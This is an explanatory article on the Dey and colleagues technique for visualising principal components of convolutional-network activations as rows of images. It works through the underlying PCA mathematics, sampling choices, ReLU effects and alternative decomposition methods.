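# Visualising principal components of convolutional activations in image space

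## The problem the method solves and where it came from

Visualising principal components in image space is a technique for studying what an image-recognition network has learned. Such a network converts a photograph into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, before it outputs a label such as "starfish". The technique takes a large sample of those lists from one layer, finds the directions along which they differ most, and shows each direction as a row of pictures. A person then tries to name what changes along the row. Nolan Dey, Eric Taylor, Bryan Tripp, Alexander Wong and Graham Taylor published it in two rather different versions, in 2020 and in 2025.

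### What a convolutional layer outputs

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of pixels, and its layers slide small filters over that grid. Each filter is a set of weights fixed by training. At each position, the layer multiplies the values under the filter by these weights and adds up the products. Each filter therefore produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs in the image and low values elsewhere. Fleuret's *Looking at activations* gives an example from AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs. Channel 151 of the network's fifth convolutional layer is a 13 × 13 grid whose values rise where the image contains the face of an animal or a person.

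A layer usually has many filters, and each produces one number at any given position. The list of these numbers is the activation vector at that position. For example, say the previous layer has three channels, with the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at some position, and the next layer has three filters that each cover only that position. The filter weights in this example come from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024). One filter has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The other two filters give 1.574 and −3.018. The layer then applies a nonlinearity, here ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation vector is (0.67, 1.57, 0). Without a nonlinearity between them, successive layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so there would be no benefit to adding layers.

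Most filters cover more than one position. In the first layer of InceptionV1, which won the classification task of a 2014 image-recognition contest, filters span 7 × 7 pixels and move two pixels at a time. Each activation vector in that layer depends on 49 pixels, which form its receptive field. A 3 × 3 filter applied directly to the layer's output would have a receptive field of 11 × 11 pixels, and receptive fields keep growing with depth.

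Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position within a channel, while others use it for the filter and its whole channel. The second usage is more convenient here because each neuron then supplies one coordinate of the activation vector at every position.

A person can't interpret an activation vector such as (0.67, 1.57, 0) from its numbers alone. The numbers have no units, and training only adjusts weights to reduce classification errors, so it doesn't name the coordinates. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) points out that the vectors researchers study are also far longer, with perhaps 512 numbers in the middle of InceptionV1. A vector becomes meaningful to a person once someone can show what kind of image patch produces it, so the problem is to get from the numbers back to a picture. *Feature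 Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a family of techniques that do this by generating example images for a network or parts of it.

### Why study directions and not single neurons

Each activation vector can be treated as a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per channel. Explaining a network neuron by neuron then means examining these axes one at a time. Researchers have done this since at least 2009, when Dumitru Erhan proposed searching for the input that most strongly activates a chosen neuron. The approach assumes that individual neurons correspond to interpretable variables, which Bau (2024) calls the local representation hypothesis in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. Some neurons seem to encode a specific concept, but many others have no known clear meaning.

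One reason is that a neuron can respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes several possible causes, two of which matter here. In the milder case, the network represents its features along perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two channels, and fur pushes the activation vector towards (1, 1) while wheels push it towards (1, −1). The first neuron then rises for both fur and wheels, but rotating the axes would give each feature its own axis. In the harder case, superposition, the network represents more features than the layer has neurons, along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Rotation cannot fully separate these features, because a layer with 512 channels has room for only 512 perpendicular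 axes. How much it helps to replace neurons with another set of perpendicular directions therefore depends on which case applies to the layer.

The other reason is that neurons rarely act alone. Carter and colleagues compare them to the letters of the alphabet. The 26 letters can spell any English word, but a reader learns much more about what English can express by seeing which letters commonly occur together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already noted that neurons are only the basis directions of activation space, and that it is unclear why these should be more special than any other direction. They cited work by Szegedy and colleagues in which random directions looked just as meaningful. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) later claimed that a network's features correspond to directions in general.

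A direction may still be no cleaner than a neuron. Carter and colleagues found what they call multi-use features, including one that seems to represent both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink inner mouth of a shark. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top label became "great white shark". They had spotted this feature in a picture made from an average of many activation vectors. Such an average is already a combination of neurons, so combinations can be ambiguous too, and the choice of combination matters.

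### Principal components in two dimensions

Principal component analysis is one way to choose directions in activation space. If a layer has only two channels, we can plot the activation vectors from many images as dots, with the first channel on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. If both channels respond to edges, a high value in one usually comes with a high value in the other, and the dots form an elongated cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the line through the centre of the cloud along its length. The second runs at right angles to it, across the width. Each dot has two new coordinates, called scores, which measure how far it lies from the centre along each line.

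Suppose the scores have a variance of 9 along the length of the cloud and 1 across it. The first component then accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance, while each channel, because of the slope, accounts for exactly half. Someone who wants to see variation and has time to inspect only one direction would do better with the component than with either channel.

A real layer works the same way with hundreds of channels. There are as many components as channels, and the analysis orders them by the variance along each, so a person can start with the largest and stop at any point. The calculation uses only the activations, without labels or human concepts, so a direction of large variance need not correspond to anything a person would name. Components are also straight lines at right angles to one another, whatever the shape of the cloud of activations.

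### Tuning dimensions

The hope that such directions will nevertheless have names comes from neuroscience. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, define a tuning dimension as "a stimulus attribute that accounts for much of the activation variance" in a group of neurons. For example, if turning an edge explains most of the variation in a group of cells' activity, the single word "angle" describes what the group responds to. For this idea, the paper cites work including Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 study of the cat's visual cortex, work by Georgopoulos and colleagues on the direction of movement in 1986, and a 2005 study by Nover and colleagues on how cells in one area of the macaque brain represent speed.

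Recording from living neurons is slow and expensive. Experimenters guess at an attribute, vary it and watch the response, and it usually takes decades of this trial and error to identify the tuning dimensions of a group of neurons. In contrast, anyone can run a million images through an artificial network and record every activation. Dey and colleagues saw that they could therefore reverse the search by gathering the activations first, using a statistical procedure to find the directions of variation, and only then asking what attribute each direction corresponds to.

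Their 2020 paper treats each principal component as a candidate tuning dimension. Because a component is a direction in activation space and a tuning dimension is a property of the stimulus, a person must look at pictures to establish the link between them. The same authors warn that this judgement is subjective, and that people more readily notice changes they expect to see.

### Attributes that researchers had found by hand

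Two earlier discoveries about InceptionV1 suggested that the search might succeed. The activation atlas of Carter and colleagues maps the kinds of activation a layer produces. They ran one million images from ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, through the network and kept one activation vector per image from a random position away from the edges. An algorithm then arranged the vectors in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. They divided this layout into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated a picture for each average.

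On the sheet for mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network, they could trace paths along which the pictures changed in ways a person can describe. One path through the region of fruit seemed to follow the size and number of fruits in the frame. Another ran from a single person to a crowd. A third seemed to follow how blurred the foliage was. They thought the network might use this blur to judge the size of objects, since close-up photographs of small insects tend to have blurred backgrounds. They also traced a path from water over beach to rocky cliffs. Dey and colleagues regard the first three paths as tuning dimensions.

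Carter and colleagues were more careful. They had drawn the paths afterwards on the flattened map, and said they did not know how the paths run in the original space of several hundred dimensions. A smooth line on the map could be crooked or broken in that space. The atlas made it plausible that a mid-level layer varies along attributes that have names, but it did not locate any direction in activation space that corresponds to them. Flattening to two dimensions also loses information, and Dey and colleagues give this as a reason for a different approach, because a layer may well have more than two or three tuning dimensions.

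The other precedent is *Curve Detectors*, in which Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2020) studied neurons that respond to curved lines, each preferring curves that face a certain way. They presented synthetic curves of varying orientation and radius and recorded the responses. Together the neurons cover all orientations, so one attribute, the curve's orientation, describes what would otherwise look like a list of separate detectors. Cammarata and colleagues also argue that these neurons have no meaningful secondary function. The complaints about muddled neurons would then not apply to them, but a description of the group can still be shorter and better than a description of each neuron.

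The neuron-by-neuron description turned out to be incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) repeats the test with synthetic curves and reports more curve-detecting features that do not correspond to single neurons. Some of these features fill gaps between the orientations that the neurons cover.

Curve orientation also hints at a difficulty for straight components. As a curve turns through a full circle, the activations of the neurons that respond to it trace a closed loop in activation space, which no single straight line can follow. One attribute may therefore be spread over two or more components, and a row of pictures along any one of them would show only part of the turn.

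### From the workshop paper to the 2025 paper

Both precedents had required people to search by hand. Dey and colleagues knew of no automatic method, and presented theirs in December 2020 at a NeurIPS workshop on vision in humans and machines. They applied it to the first two layers of InceptionV1 and compared principal component analysis with three other methods of finding directions. To show a point in activation space, they adjusted an artificial image until the network's activations resembled that point. They tested the procedure by checking by eye whether the images revealed the attributes they expected. For a synthetic bank of stripe-detecting filters that they had built, they knew the attributes in advance. For the two InceptionV1 layers, they based their expectations on earlier studies. They left the later layers for future work. Those layers have at least 192 neurons each, and it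 was no longer obvious what a correct answer would look like.

Dey's master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization* (2021), combined this work with a second article that changed how the pictures were made. He describes the new method as simple and greatly improved, and it allowed him to study every layer of AlexNet. The comparison also changed, from one between two statistical methods to one between principal components and neurons.

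The later version, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It focuses on AlexNet, and an accompanying interactive page covers three more networks. It uses real image patches instead of the artificial images, and it replaces the check against expected attributes with two measurements and a user study. The measurements are the explained variance and the loss of accuracy after ablation (removing a direction from the activations). In the user study, 22 participants had to tell a correctly ordered row of pictures from a shuffled one.

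The change of title can mislead anyone following up a citation. The preprint record dates from 5 November 2020, with a revision a month later, but since 19 March 2025 it has shown the new paper by default. A citation that gives only the preprint number may therefore refer to either text.

### The procedure in five steps

Both versions share the same sequence, and the two-channel cloud is enough to follow it.

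1. Collect. Run many images through the network up to the chosen layer, and keep one activation vector from each, taken at a random position. In the two-channel example this produces the dots on the sheet.
2. Fit. Compute the centre of the cloud and its principal components.
3. Sample. Choose one component and mark evenly spaced points along it, from the lowest score that occurs in the collected data to the highest. All other scores stay at zero, so that the points lie on a line through the centre.
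4. Invert. Convert each marked point from scores back into the layer's own coordinates, one number per channel. The result is a target activation.
5. Render. For each target activation, produce or find an image whose activation comes close to it, and set the images side by side in the order of their scores.

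## Collecting activations and fitting the components

The first two steps of the procedure limit what the pictures can show. Principal components summarise a table of numbers with one row per activation vector and one column per channel, and someone has to choose what goes into that table.

### One activation vector per image

In 2020, Dey and colleagues filled the table using the activation atlas's sampling method. They took one activation vector from each of one million ImageNet images, at a random position at least one step from the border.

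They chose the position at random because some features turn up mostly in the middle of photographs. A sample taken only from the centre of the grid would include too many faces and animals, and too little sky, grass and floor.

The margin reduces the effect of padding. Near the border, a filter extends beyond the image, and the layer usually fills in the missing values with zeros. This creates a sharp boundary that is not in the photograph, and an edge detector may respond to it. The first layer of InceptionV1 outputs a 112 × 112 grid, so the margin removes 444 of 12,544 positions, or less than 4 per cent. On a 13 × 13 grid, such as the one in AlexNet's fifth layer, it would remove 48 of 169. It would also remove a smaller share of the affected positions there, because each layer spreads the effect of padding further inwards.

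Keeping only one vector per image saves memory. The first layer of InceptionV1 has 64 channels, so a single image produces 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, that is about 3.2 MB, and a million images would need about 3.2 TB. One vector takes 64 × 4 = 256 bytes, so a million of them take 256 MB, which fits easily in a laptop's memory. The full grids would also add less information than their size suggests, because neighbouring vectors depend on overlapping sets of pixels. In this layer, two vectors side by side share 35 of their 49 pixels.

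The memory argument is weaker than it looks for principal component analysis alone, because the fit needs only running totals. A program could read every vector of every image, add it to the totals and then discard it. But Dey and colleagues also wanted to try other methods on the same table, and those generally need the individual vectors.

The method may not need a million images. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that 100,000 activation vectors were often sufficient, and Dey and colleagues thought a much smaller sample than theirs would probably be enough. A rough calculation supports this for the variances. If the scores are normally distributed, the typical relative error of a variance estimated from N vectors is √(2/N), which is 0.14 per cent for a million vectors and 0.45 per cent for 100,000.

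### From the table to the components

Call the table A. It has N rows, one per image, and c columns, one per channel, and row i is the activation vector aᵢ. The fit starts with the mean activation:

μ = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N

Subtracting μ from every row moves the centre of the cloud to the origin and gives a centred table, X. Without this step, the first direction could point from the origin to the centre of the cloud, which has little to do with how the vectors differ from one another.

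The next step is to compute the covariance matrix:

C = XᵀX / (N − 1)

The covariance matrix has c rows and c columns, where c is the number of channels. Its diagonal holds the variance of each channel. Each other entry is positive if two channels tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

Now take any direction v of length 1. The score of an activation vector along v is (aᵢ − μ) · v, and the variance of these scores over all images is vᵀCv. The first principal component is the direction that makes this variance as large as possible. At the maximum, v satisfies

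Cv = λv

so multiplying v by the matrix stretches it without turning it. A direction with this property is an eigenvector of C, and the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ gives vᵀCv = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance of the scores. The second component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on until there are c components. The explained variance of the first k components is the sum of their eigenvalues divided by the sum of all c eigenvalues.

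The two-channel cloud described earlier has a variance of 9 along its length and 1 across it. Its covariance matrix has 5 in both diagonal entries and 4 in both off-diagonal entries. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the components are these two directions, scaled to length 1, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. If the mean activation is (4, 4) and an image patch produces (7, 6), the deviation from the mean is (3, 2), and the scores are (3 + 2)/√2 ≈ 3.54 and (3 − 2)/√2 ≈ 0.71.

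The squared scores are 12.5 and 0.5, which add up to 13, the squared length of the deviation. If we kept only the first score, the squared error would be 0.5. The total is the same whichever direction we choose, so the direction that captures the most variance also leaves the smallest average squared error when we rebuild the activations from it.

Neither goal involves meaning, and *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls the components' lack of human interpretability a major bottleneck. It also shows that principal components explain a network's predictions most fully only under very strict conditions, one of which is that the layers above preserve distances between activations. Real layers can amplify small differences and suppress large ones, so a component with a large eigenvalue may not matter much for the classification.

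The size of the calculation depends on what counts as a column. If each channel is a column, 64 channels give a covariance matrix with only 4,096 entries. *EigenGame PCA as a Nash Equilibrium* (2021) computes the first 32 components of a table of activations from the deep classifier ResNet-200 on ImageNet. That table has about a million rows and 20 million columns. Its covariance matrix would have 400 trillion entries and take up 1.6 petabytes, which is too large to compute directly. Dey and colleagues avoid the problem by treating all positions as interchangeable.

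### Before or after the nonlinearity

The 2025 version collects a layer's weighted sums rather than the values that remain after the ReLU. The fully connected layers of AlexNet have no grid of positions, so all of a layer's values for an image form one vector.

The 2020 paper does not specify whether it uses activations from before or after the ReLU. It notes that most activations are zero or near zero, and one of the methods it tries accepts only non-negative numbers. Both facts suggest that it uses activations from after the ReLU.

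The main advantage of the weighted sums is that they preserve the shape of the cloud. Suppose one filter detects edges that go from dark to light and another detects the reverse, so that the second weighted sum is always the negative of the first. The points then lie on a straight line, and one component explains all of the variance. ReLU bends this line into an L, because at most one of the two values can be positive at any position. If the weighted sums follow a bell curve around zero, the first component then explains only about 73 per cent of the variance, and a second is needed to account for the bend. A straight line through the L also passes through negative values that no ReLU can output, which is a problem when points on the line are used as target activations.

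ReLU also changes which channels dominate. If the weighted sums of two channels both have a variance of 1, but one has a mean of 0 and the other a mean of −2, their variances after the ReLU are about 0.34 and 0.006. The second channel therefore contributes very little to components fitted after the ReLU, although it counts as much as the first in components fitted before it.

There is a good argument for fitting the components to the values after the ReLU, though. The ReLU turns both −1 and −5 into 0, so the difference between them has no effect on the rest of the network. A component fitted to the weighted sums may mostly describe such differences. The weighted sums are still better for describing what the layer's filters measure.

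### What the table leaves out

The table has no column for position, so shuffling an image's vectors around its grid would not change the table's contents. The components can therefore capture spatial arrangement only within a receptive field. If a layer's receptive fields are just large enough for one eye, the components can describe eyes but not two eyes above a mouth.

Rare features enter the table but have little influence on the fit. A feature that shifts the activation vector by a distance d at a share p of positions contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance along its direction. A feature with d = 10 that occurs once in a thousand positions therefore contributes about 0.1, while one with d = 1 that occurs at half of all positions contributes 0.25, although its effect is ten times weaker. Drawing positions at random further reduces the influence of small objects, because a position drawn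 from a photograph will usually fall outside an object that covers 1 per cent of it.

The components cannot reflect anything absent from the images used to fit them. "Activation Atlas" notes the same limit for its maps and advises drawing the sample from the same distribution as the images one wants to understand. It uses the training set to show what the network learned to recognise, and suggests putting a different dataset through the same network to inspect that dataset. Components fitted to medical scans would differ from components fitted to ImageNet, even with identical weights, so a component describes how a network responds to a particular set of images.

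### What the fit leaves undetermined

If v satisfies Cv = λv, then −v does too, so the sign of a component is arbitrary. Software picks the sign by convention, and the opposite choice would show the same row of pictures in reverse. A statement such as "the third component increases with brightness" can therefore only mean that brightness changes along that component.

A more serious ambiguity arises when two eigenvalues are nearly equal. A cloud that is as wide as it is long has no longest direction, so any pair of perpendicular lines through its centre would serve equally well as components. In a real sample, the cloud is always slightly longer in one direction, but that direction may be due to chance in the sampling.

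We can estimate how far the directions wander. If the activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, the typical tilt between a component from the sample and the true one, within the plane of two components, is about

√(λ₁λ₂) / ((λ₁ − λ₂)√N)

in radians. With eigenvalues of 9 and 1 and a million vectors, that is about 0.02 degrees. With eigenvalues of 4.00 and 3.98, it is about 11 degrees for a million vectors and more than 30 for 100,000. So a sample that is large enough to measure the variances precisely may still be too small to fix the directions.

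Near-equal eigenvalues are expected wherever a layer represents an attribute evenly, as with the loop for curve orientation. If the images contain all orientations equally often, two components of equal variance span the loop's plane. One sample might yield a component that runs from curves facing up to curves facing down, and another sample a component that runs from one diagonal orientation to its opposite. The two samples would then produce different rows of pictures from the same plane.

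*EigenGame PCA as a Nash Equilibrium* distinguishes algorithms that find only the space spanned by the leading components from those that find the components themselves. The distinction matters for this method because a person looks at individual components. A simple precaution is to split the images in half, fit the components to each half separately and compare them. If a pair of components rotates between the halves, it is safer to interpret them together.

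### Scaling and the number of components

The components also depend on the scale of each channel, which can change without affecting the network's output. Multiplying a filter's weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10, even after the ReLU, but dividing the corresponding weights in the next layer by 10 cancels the change. In the two-channel example, rescaling the first channel this way would raise its variance from 5 to 500. The first component would then lie within 5 degrees of that channel's axis and explain 99.6 per cent of the variance. Dividing every channel by its standard deviation before the fit removes this dependence, but gives a channel that barely varies the same influence as one that varies a lot.

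Whitening also divides each score by the square root of its component's eigenvalue, so that every component has a variance of 1. If the inverse transform multiplies the scores by the same square roots, whitening does not change the target activations along a principal component. But it does change which activations count as similar, because a step along a weak component counts as much as a step along a strong one. It also amplifies any noise in the weak components. The atlas's makers found that whitening can improve their generated pictures, but said that they did not fully understand why.

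The number of components kept does not affect the components themselves, so the first three are the same whether the analyst asks for three or six. Dey and colleagues kept 3 or 6 for their synthetic bank of 28 filters and 16 for each of the two InceptionV1 layers, while their 2025 interactive page shows up to 64 in descending order of variance. In practice, human attention limits the number. According to the 2020 paper, interpreting one row of pictures takes about two minutes, so 16 components take about half an hour and a full set for a layer of 192 channels takes more than six hours.

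*Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) cites evidence from Raghu and colleagues that trained networks perform equally well with only a fraction as many directions as neurons. They chose these directions with SVCCA, which combines singular value decomposition, a standard way to compute principal components, with a search for directions that two sets of activations share. Because SVCCA does not select directions by variance alone, the result does not guarantee that the components with the largest variance are the right ones to keep. A feature that is rare but decisive for a few classes could easily rank low by variance.

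### Other ways to choose directions

Principal component analysis rotates the axes of activation space, and an arbitrary rotation can make them harder to interpret. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tests this on the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The paper applies random rotations of increasing size and counts how many distinct visual concepts line up with single axes. The count falls as the rotation grows. A complete rotation also makes the axes significantly less interpretable in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Rotation reduces interpretability without destroying information, since the next layer could undo it and compute the same output.

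This finding conflicts with the earlier impression of Szegedy and colleagues that random directions look as meaningful as neurons. Principal component analysis derives its directions from the data, not at random, so the experiment does not settle whether those directions are readable. But it does show that the rule for choosing directions matters, and several other rules can replace principal component analysis in the procedure.

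Independent component analysis (ICA) treats each activation vector as a mixture of sources and looks for directions along which the scores are statistically independent. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, which is all that principal component analysis ensures. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have uncorrelated coordinates, but a point at the far right has a height of zero, so one coordinate gives information about the other. ICA algorithms commonly whiten the data first, then search for the rotation that makes the distribution of scores least like a bell curve, because mixtures of independent sources tend to be closer to a bell curve than the sources themselves.

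Once ICA undoes the whitening, its directions need not be perpendicular. Suppose fur pushes the activation vector towards (2, 1) and wheels push it towards (0, 1). Principal component analysis can match at most one of these directions, while ICA can in principle recover both. Dey and colleagues suggest that this freedom is why ICA found an attribute of their synthetic filters that principal component analysis missed. But ICA components have no natural order of importance, and they can change with the number requested.

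Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates the table A as a product WH, where W and H contain no negative numbers. Each row of H is a part, and each row of W lists how much of every part one activation vector contains. Parts therefore add up without cancelling each other. NMF needs non-negative input, so it can't be applied to raw weighted sums, which may be negative. It also doesn't subtract the mean, so a zero in W means that a part is absent, whereas in principal component analysis a zero corresponds to the mean activation. Each part can be sampled only in the positive direction.

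Locally linear embedding (LLE) does not assume that activations vary along straight directions. It finds each activation vector's nearest neighbours in activation space and calculates the weights that best reconstruct the vector from them. It then places all the vectors in a space of fewer dimensions where the same weights still reconstruct each vector from its neighbours. LLE can therefore unroll a curved sheet of activations. But it provides no single formula for converting the new coordinates back into activations, so the inverse has to be approximated, such as by blending nearby activations.

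A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct activation vectors through an intermediate layer of features. An encoder turns each vector into feature values, and a decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction per feature, each scaled by that feature's value. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the feature values, so only a few features are active at a time. The intermediate layer usually has more features than the original layer has channels, and the features' directions need not be perpendicular, so sparse autoencoders can address superposition. The features depend on the random starting weights, the strength of the penalty and the number of features. In 2020, Dey and colleagues left out methods based on deep learning because they wanted a method that was not sensitive to such settings.

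## Choosing points along a component and inverting the transform

Showing a component as pictures requires particular activation vectors that lie along it, and a short formula supplies them:

target activation = μ + t·v

Here μ is the mean activation, v is the component, scaled to length 1, and t is the score. The m evenly spaced scores between the observed extremes are:

tⱼ = t_min + (j − 1)(t_max − t_min) / (m − 1), for j = 1, …, m

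The other components do not appear in the formula because their scores are all zero.

For example, a layer might have two channels, a mean activation of (2, 1) and a first component of (0.8, 0.6). If the observed scores run from −3 to 5 and the row has five pictures, the targets are as follows.

| Score t | Departure from the mean, t·v | Target activation |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | (−2.4, −1.8) | (−0.4, −0.8) |
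| −1 | (−0.8, −0.6) | (1.2, 0.4) |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | (2.8, 1.6) |
| 3 | (2.4, 1.8) | (4.4, 2.8) |
| 5 | (4, 3) | (6, 4) |

Each step adds 1.6 to the first channel and 1.2 to the second. In a layer with 64 channels, each step changes all 64, again in fixed proportions.

A score of zero gives the mean activation, and scores of 3 and −3 give equal and opposite departures from it. Dey and colleagues therefore treat the two ends of a row as opposite concepts. In the first layer of InceptionV1, for example, one direction runs from dark/light edges to light/dark edges. But the opposite of a feature may be its absence. Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 at one position in a hundred and is absent elsewhere. The mean is then 0.1, and the scores run from −0.1 to 9.9. In a row of 32 pictures, only the first has a negative score, and its activation is almost identical to the mean. The mean activation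 is in the middle of a row only if the highest and lowest scores are equally far from zero. In the five-picture example, it falls between the second and third pictures.

### Targets that no image can produce

The first target in the table, (−0.4, −0.8), is a possible pair of weighted sums, but no image could reproduce it after a ReLU, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

Taking the range from real activations doesn't prevent this problem. After a ReLU, the lowest possible score in the example comes from a patch where both channels are zero. It differs from the mean by (−2, −1), so its score is −2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = −2.2. If we use this as the lowest score in the row, the first target is (0.24, −0.32), which is also impossible. The patch's score of 0.4 on the second component, (−0.6, 0.8), would bring the second channel back up to zero, but setting that score to zero removes the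 correction.

A ReLU can output a point on the line only if μₖ + t·vₖ is at least zero for every channel k. In the example, the second channel sets the limit, at a score of about −1.67. In a layer with hundreds of channels, the limit can be very close to zero, because a channel that rarely responds has a mean close to zero. A channel with a mean of 0.1 and a coefficient of −0.2 in v turns negative as soon as t exceeds 0.5. Since v usually has both positive and negative coefficients, the points at both ends of a row may be impossible after a ReLU.

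An analyst could stop the row at the limit or replace negative values with zeros. In the example, replacing them turns (−0.4, −0.8) into (0, 0), which a patch can produce. However, (0, 0) is not on the line and has a score of −2.2 instead of −3, so the row no longer isolates the first component.

Points along components fitted to the weighted sums, as in the 2025 version, can have negative values. In the first layer of InceptionV1, there may be almost no other limits on which points an image can produce. Each filter there multiplies 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 pixel values (three colours at each of 49 pixels) by its weights, and there are only 64 filters. If no filter is a weighted combination of the others, then for any 64 weighted sums there is a set of pixel values that produces them, as long as those values stay within the range from black to white. Deeper layers have no such guarantee, because their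 inputs are the outputs of earlier layers.

### Even steps or equal shares

In 2020, Dey and colleagues tried spacing the scores between the two ends evenly, and also spacing them so that the same share of the collected activations fell between each pair of neighbours. They used 32 points per direction, which they found was enough to show the differences along it. The evenly spaced points gave the most informative pictures. Equal shares crowded the points near zero, since most activations are zero or close to it.

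The crowding is strong even for normally distributed scores. Among a million of them, the highest is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest about as far below it. If 32 evenly spaced points cover this range, 20 of them lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, where fewer than 5 per cent of the activations are. If the points instead divide the activations into equal shares, with the same two end points, the other 30 all lie within two standard deviations of the mean. The first step in the row then goes from −4.9 to −1.85 standard deviations, and most of the remaining pictures are nearly identical to their neighbours.

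Even spacing also keeps neighbouring targets the same distance apart in activation space, so if two neighbouring pictures look very different, uneven sampling can't be the reason. Choosing points with equal shares of the activations between them would be better for showing what a typical activation looks like. Most pictures in an evenly spaced row show rare cases, so a viewer may think the layer responds strongly far more often than it does.

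Dey and colleagues had no measure of interpretability, so they judged the two rows by eye. They illustrate the comparison with one direction, the first independent component of InceptionV1's first layer, and show 6 of the 32 pictures from each row. Rows whose pictures differ more tend to look more informative, and even spacing necessarily makes the targets differ more. The comparison is therefore a good reason to prefer even spacing for naming a direction, but it isn't evidence that the evenly spaced row represents the layer's activations more faithfully.

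### How far the ends should reach

The observed minimum and maximum each come from a single activation vector, at one position in one image. They also depend on how many images the analyst collects. For normally distributed scores, the typical maximum is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in a sample of 1,000, 4.4 in a sample of 100,000 and 4.9 in a sample of a million. If the distribution falls off exponentially on both sides of the mean, the typical maximum roughly doubles, from 4.8 standard deviations in a sample of 1,000 to 9.7 in a sample of a million. Two analysts who find the same component can therefore produce different rows.

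One unusual image can cause a bigger problem. Suppose a corrupted file scores 25 in the two-channel example, while all other scores still lie between −3 and 5. The five evenly spaced scores are now −3, 4, 11, 18 and 25, so the last three pictures show a region that contains only the corrupted file. With 32 pictures, 23 would lie outside the range of the other scores.

Statisticians usually set the limits in standard deviations of the scores. A "mode of variation" is the same line, μ + t·v, with t commonly running from two or three standard deviations below zero to the same number above it. The standard deviation is √λ, where λ is the component's eigenvalue. It depends on the whole sample, so it does not grow systematically with the number of images.

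Active shape models, which Tim Cootes, Chris Taylor and colleagues developed in the 1990s to locate objects such as hands in images, use this kind of limit. A person marks corresponding points, such as the tip of the index finger, on many example outlines. The coordinates of these points form one vector per outline, and principal component analysis finds how the outlines vary. The usual limit for each score is about three standard deviations, which keeps the model's shapes similar to the examples. The inverse transform gives a list of coordinates, which can be plotted directly as a picture.

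In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) applied principal component analysis to networks that generate images, and used the components to control attributes such as lighting and viewpoint. These networks turn a list of numbers directly into a picture, so they could see how the image changed as a score moved away from the mean. In the settings they describe, roughly the first ten components work well within two standard deviations of the mean, and the image becomes unrealistic beyond that. A much later component, which they associate with the roundness of a face, works well out to 20 standard deviations.

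No single number of standard deviations therefore suits every component. This may be partly because a standard deviation is a much shorter distance along a weak component. If it is a tenth as long as the first component's, 20 standard deviations along the weak component cover the same distance as 2 along the first. The figures are not fully comparable, though, because Härkönen and colleagues apply many of these changes to only some of the generator's layers, and the wide range for face roundness also relies on a setting that pulls images towards the average.

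Limits set in standard deviations also suit some distributions better than others. Härkönen and colleagues plotted the scores of a network that generates faces and found distributions with a single peak, no heavy tails and only slight asymmetry. The activations of a classifier can be much more lopsided. In the two-channel example, if the standard deviation is 2, a limit of two standard deviations gives a range from −4 to 4. The lower end is below every observed score, and the upper end excludes the strongest responses, which might have been the easiest to name.

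Percentiles would be a reasonable compromise. A row from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile leaves out 1,000 vectors at each end of a sample of a million, so a single corrupted file has almost no influence on it. The row covers about 3.1 standard deviations on each side of the mean if the scores are normally distributed, and its limits adjust if the scores are skewed. However, it may leave out a feature that occurs at fewer than one position in a thousand.

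### One extreme score and zeros elsewhere

Even with sensible limits, the targets are unlike real activations because every score except one is zero. Suppose the highest score in the example, 5, comes from a patch with activation vector (5.1, 5.2), which also scores 1.5 on the second component. Setting that second score to zero gives the last target in the table, (6, 4). The second channel is slightly higher than the first in the patch, but a third lower than the first in the target.

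The gap is much wider in a real layer. If a layer has 64 channels and its scores are independent and normally distributed, the chance that all 63 other scores of an activation vector lie within half a standard deviation of zero is about 1 in 2 × 10²⁶, so a million images will not contain one such case. A target is therefore unusual mainly because its 63 other scores are all exactly average, and only partly because one score is extreme.

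How much this matters depends on the component's explained variance. Under the same assumptions, if a component explains 20 per cent of the variance and an activation vector lies 4.9 standard deviations from the mean along it, the component typically accounts for about 86 per cent of the vector's squared distance from the mean, so the target is a fair approximation of the real activation. If the component explains only 1 per cent of the variance, the share falls to about 20 per cent, and even the patch with the highest score differs from the average patch mostly along other components.

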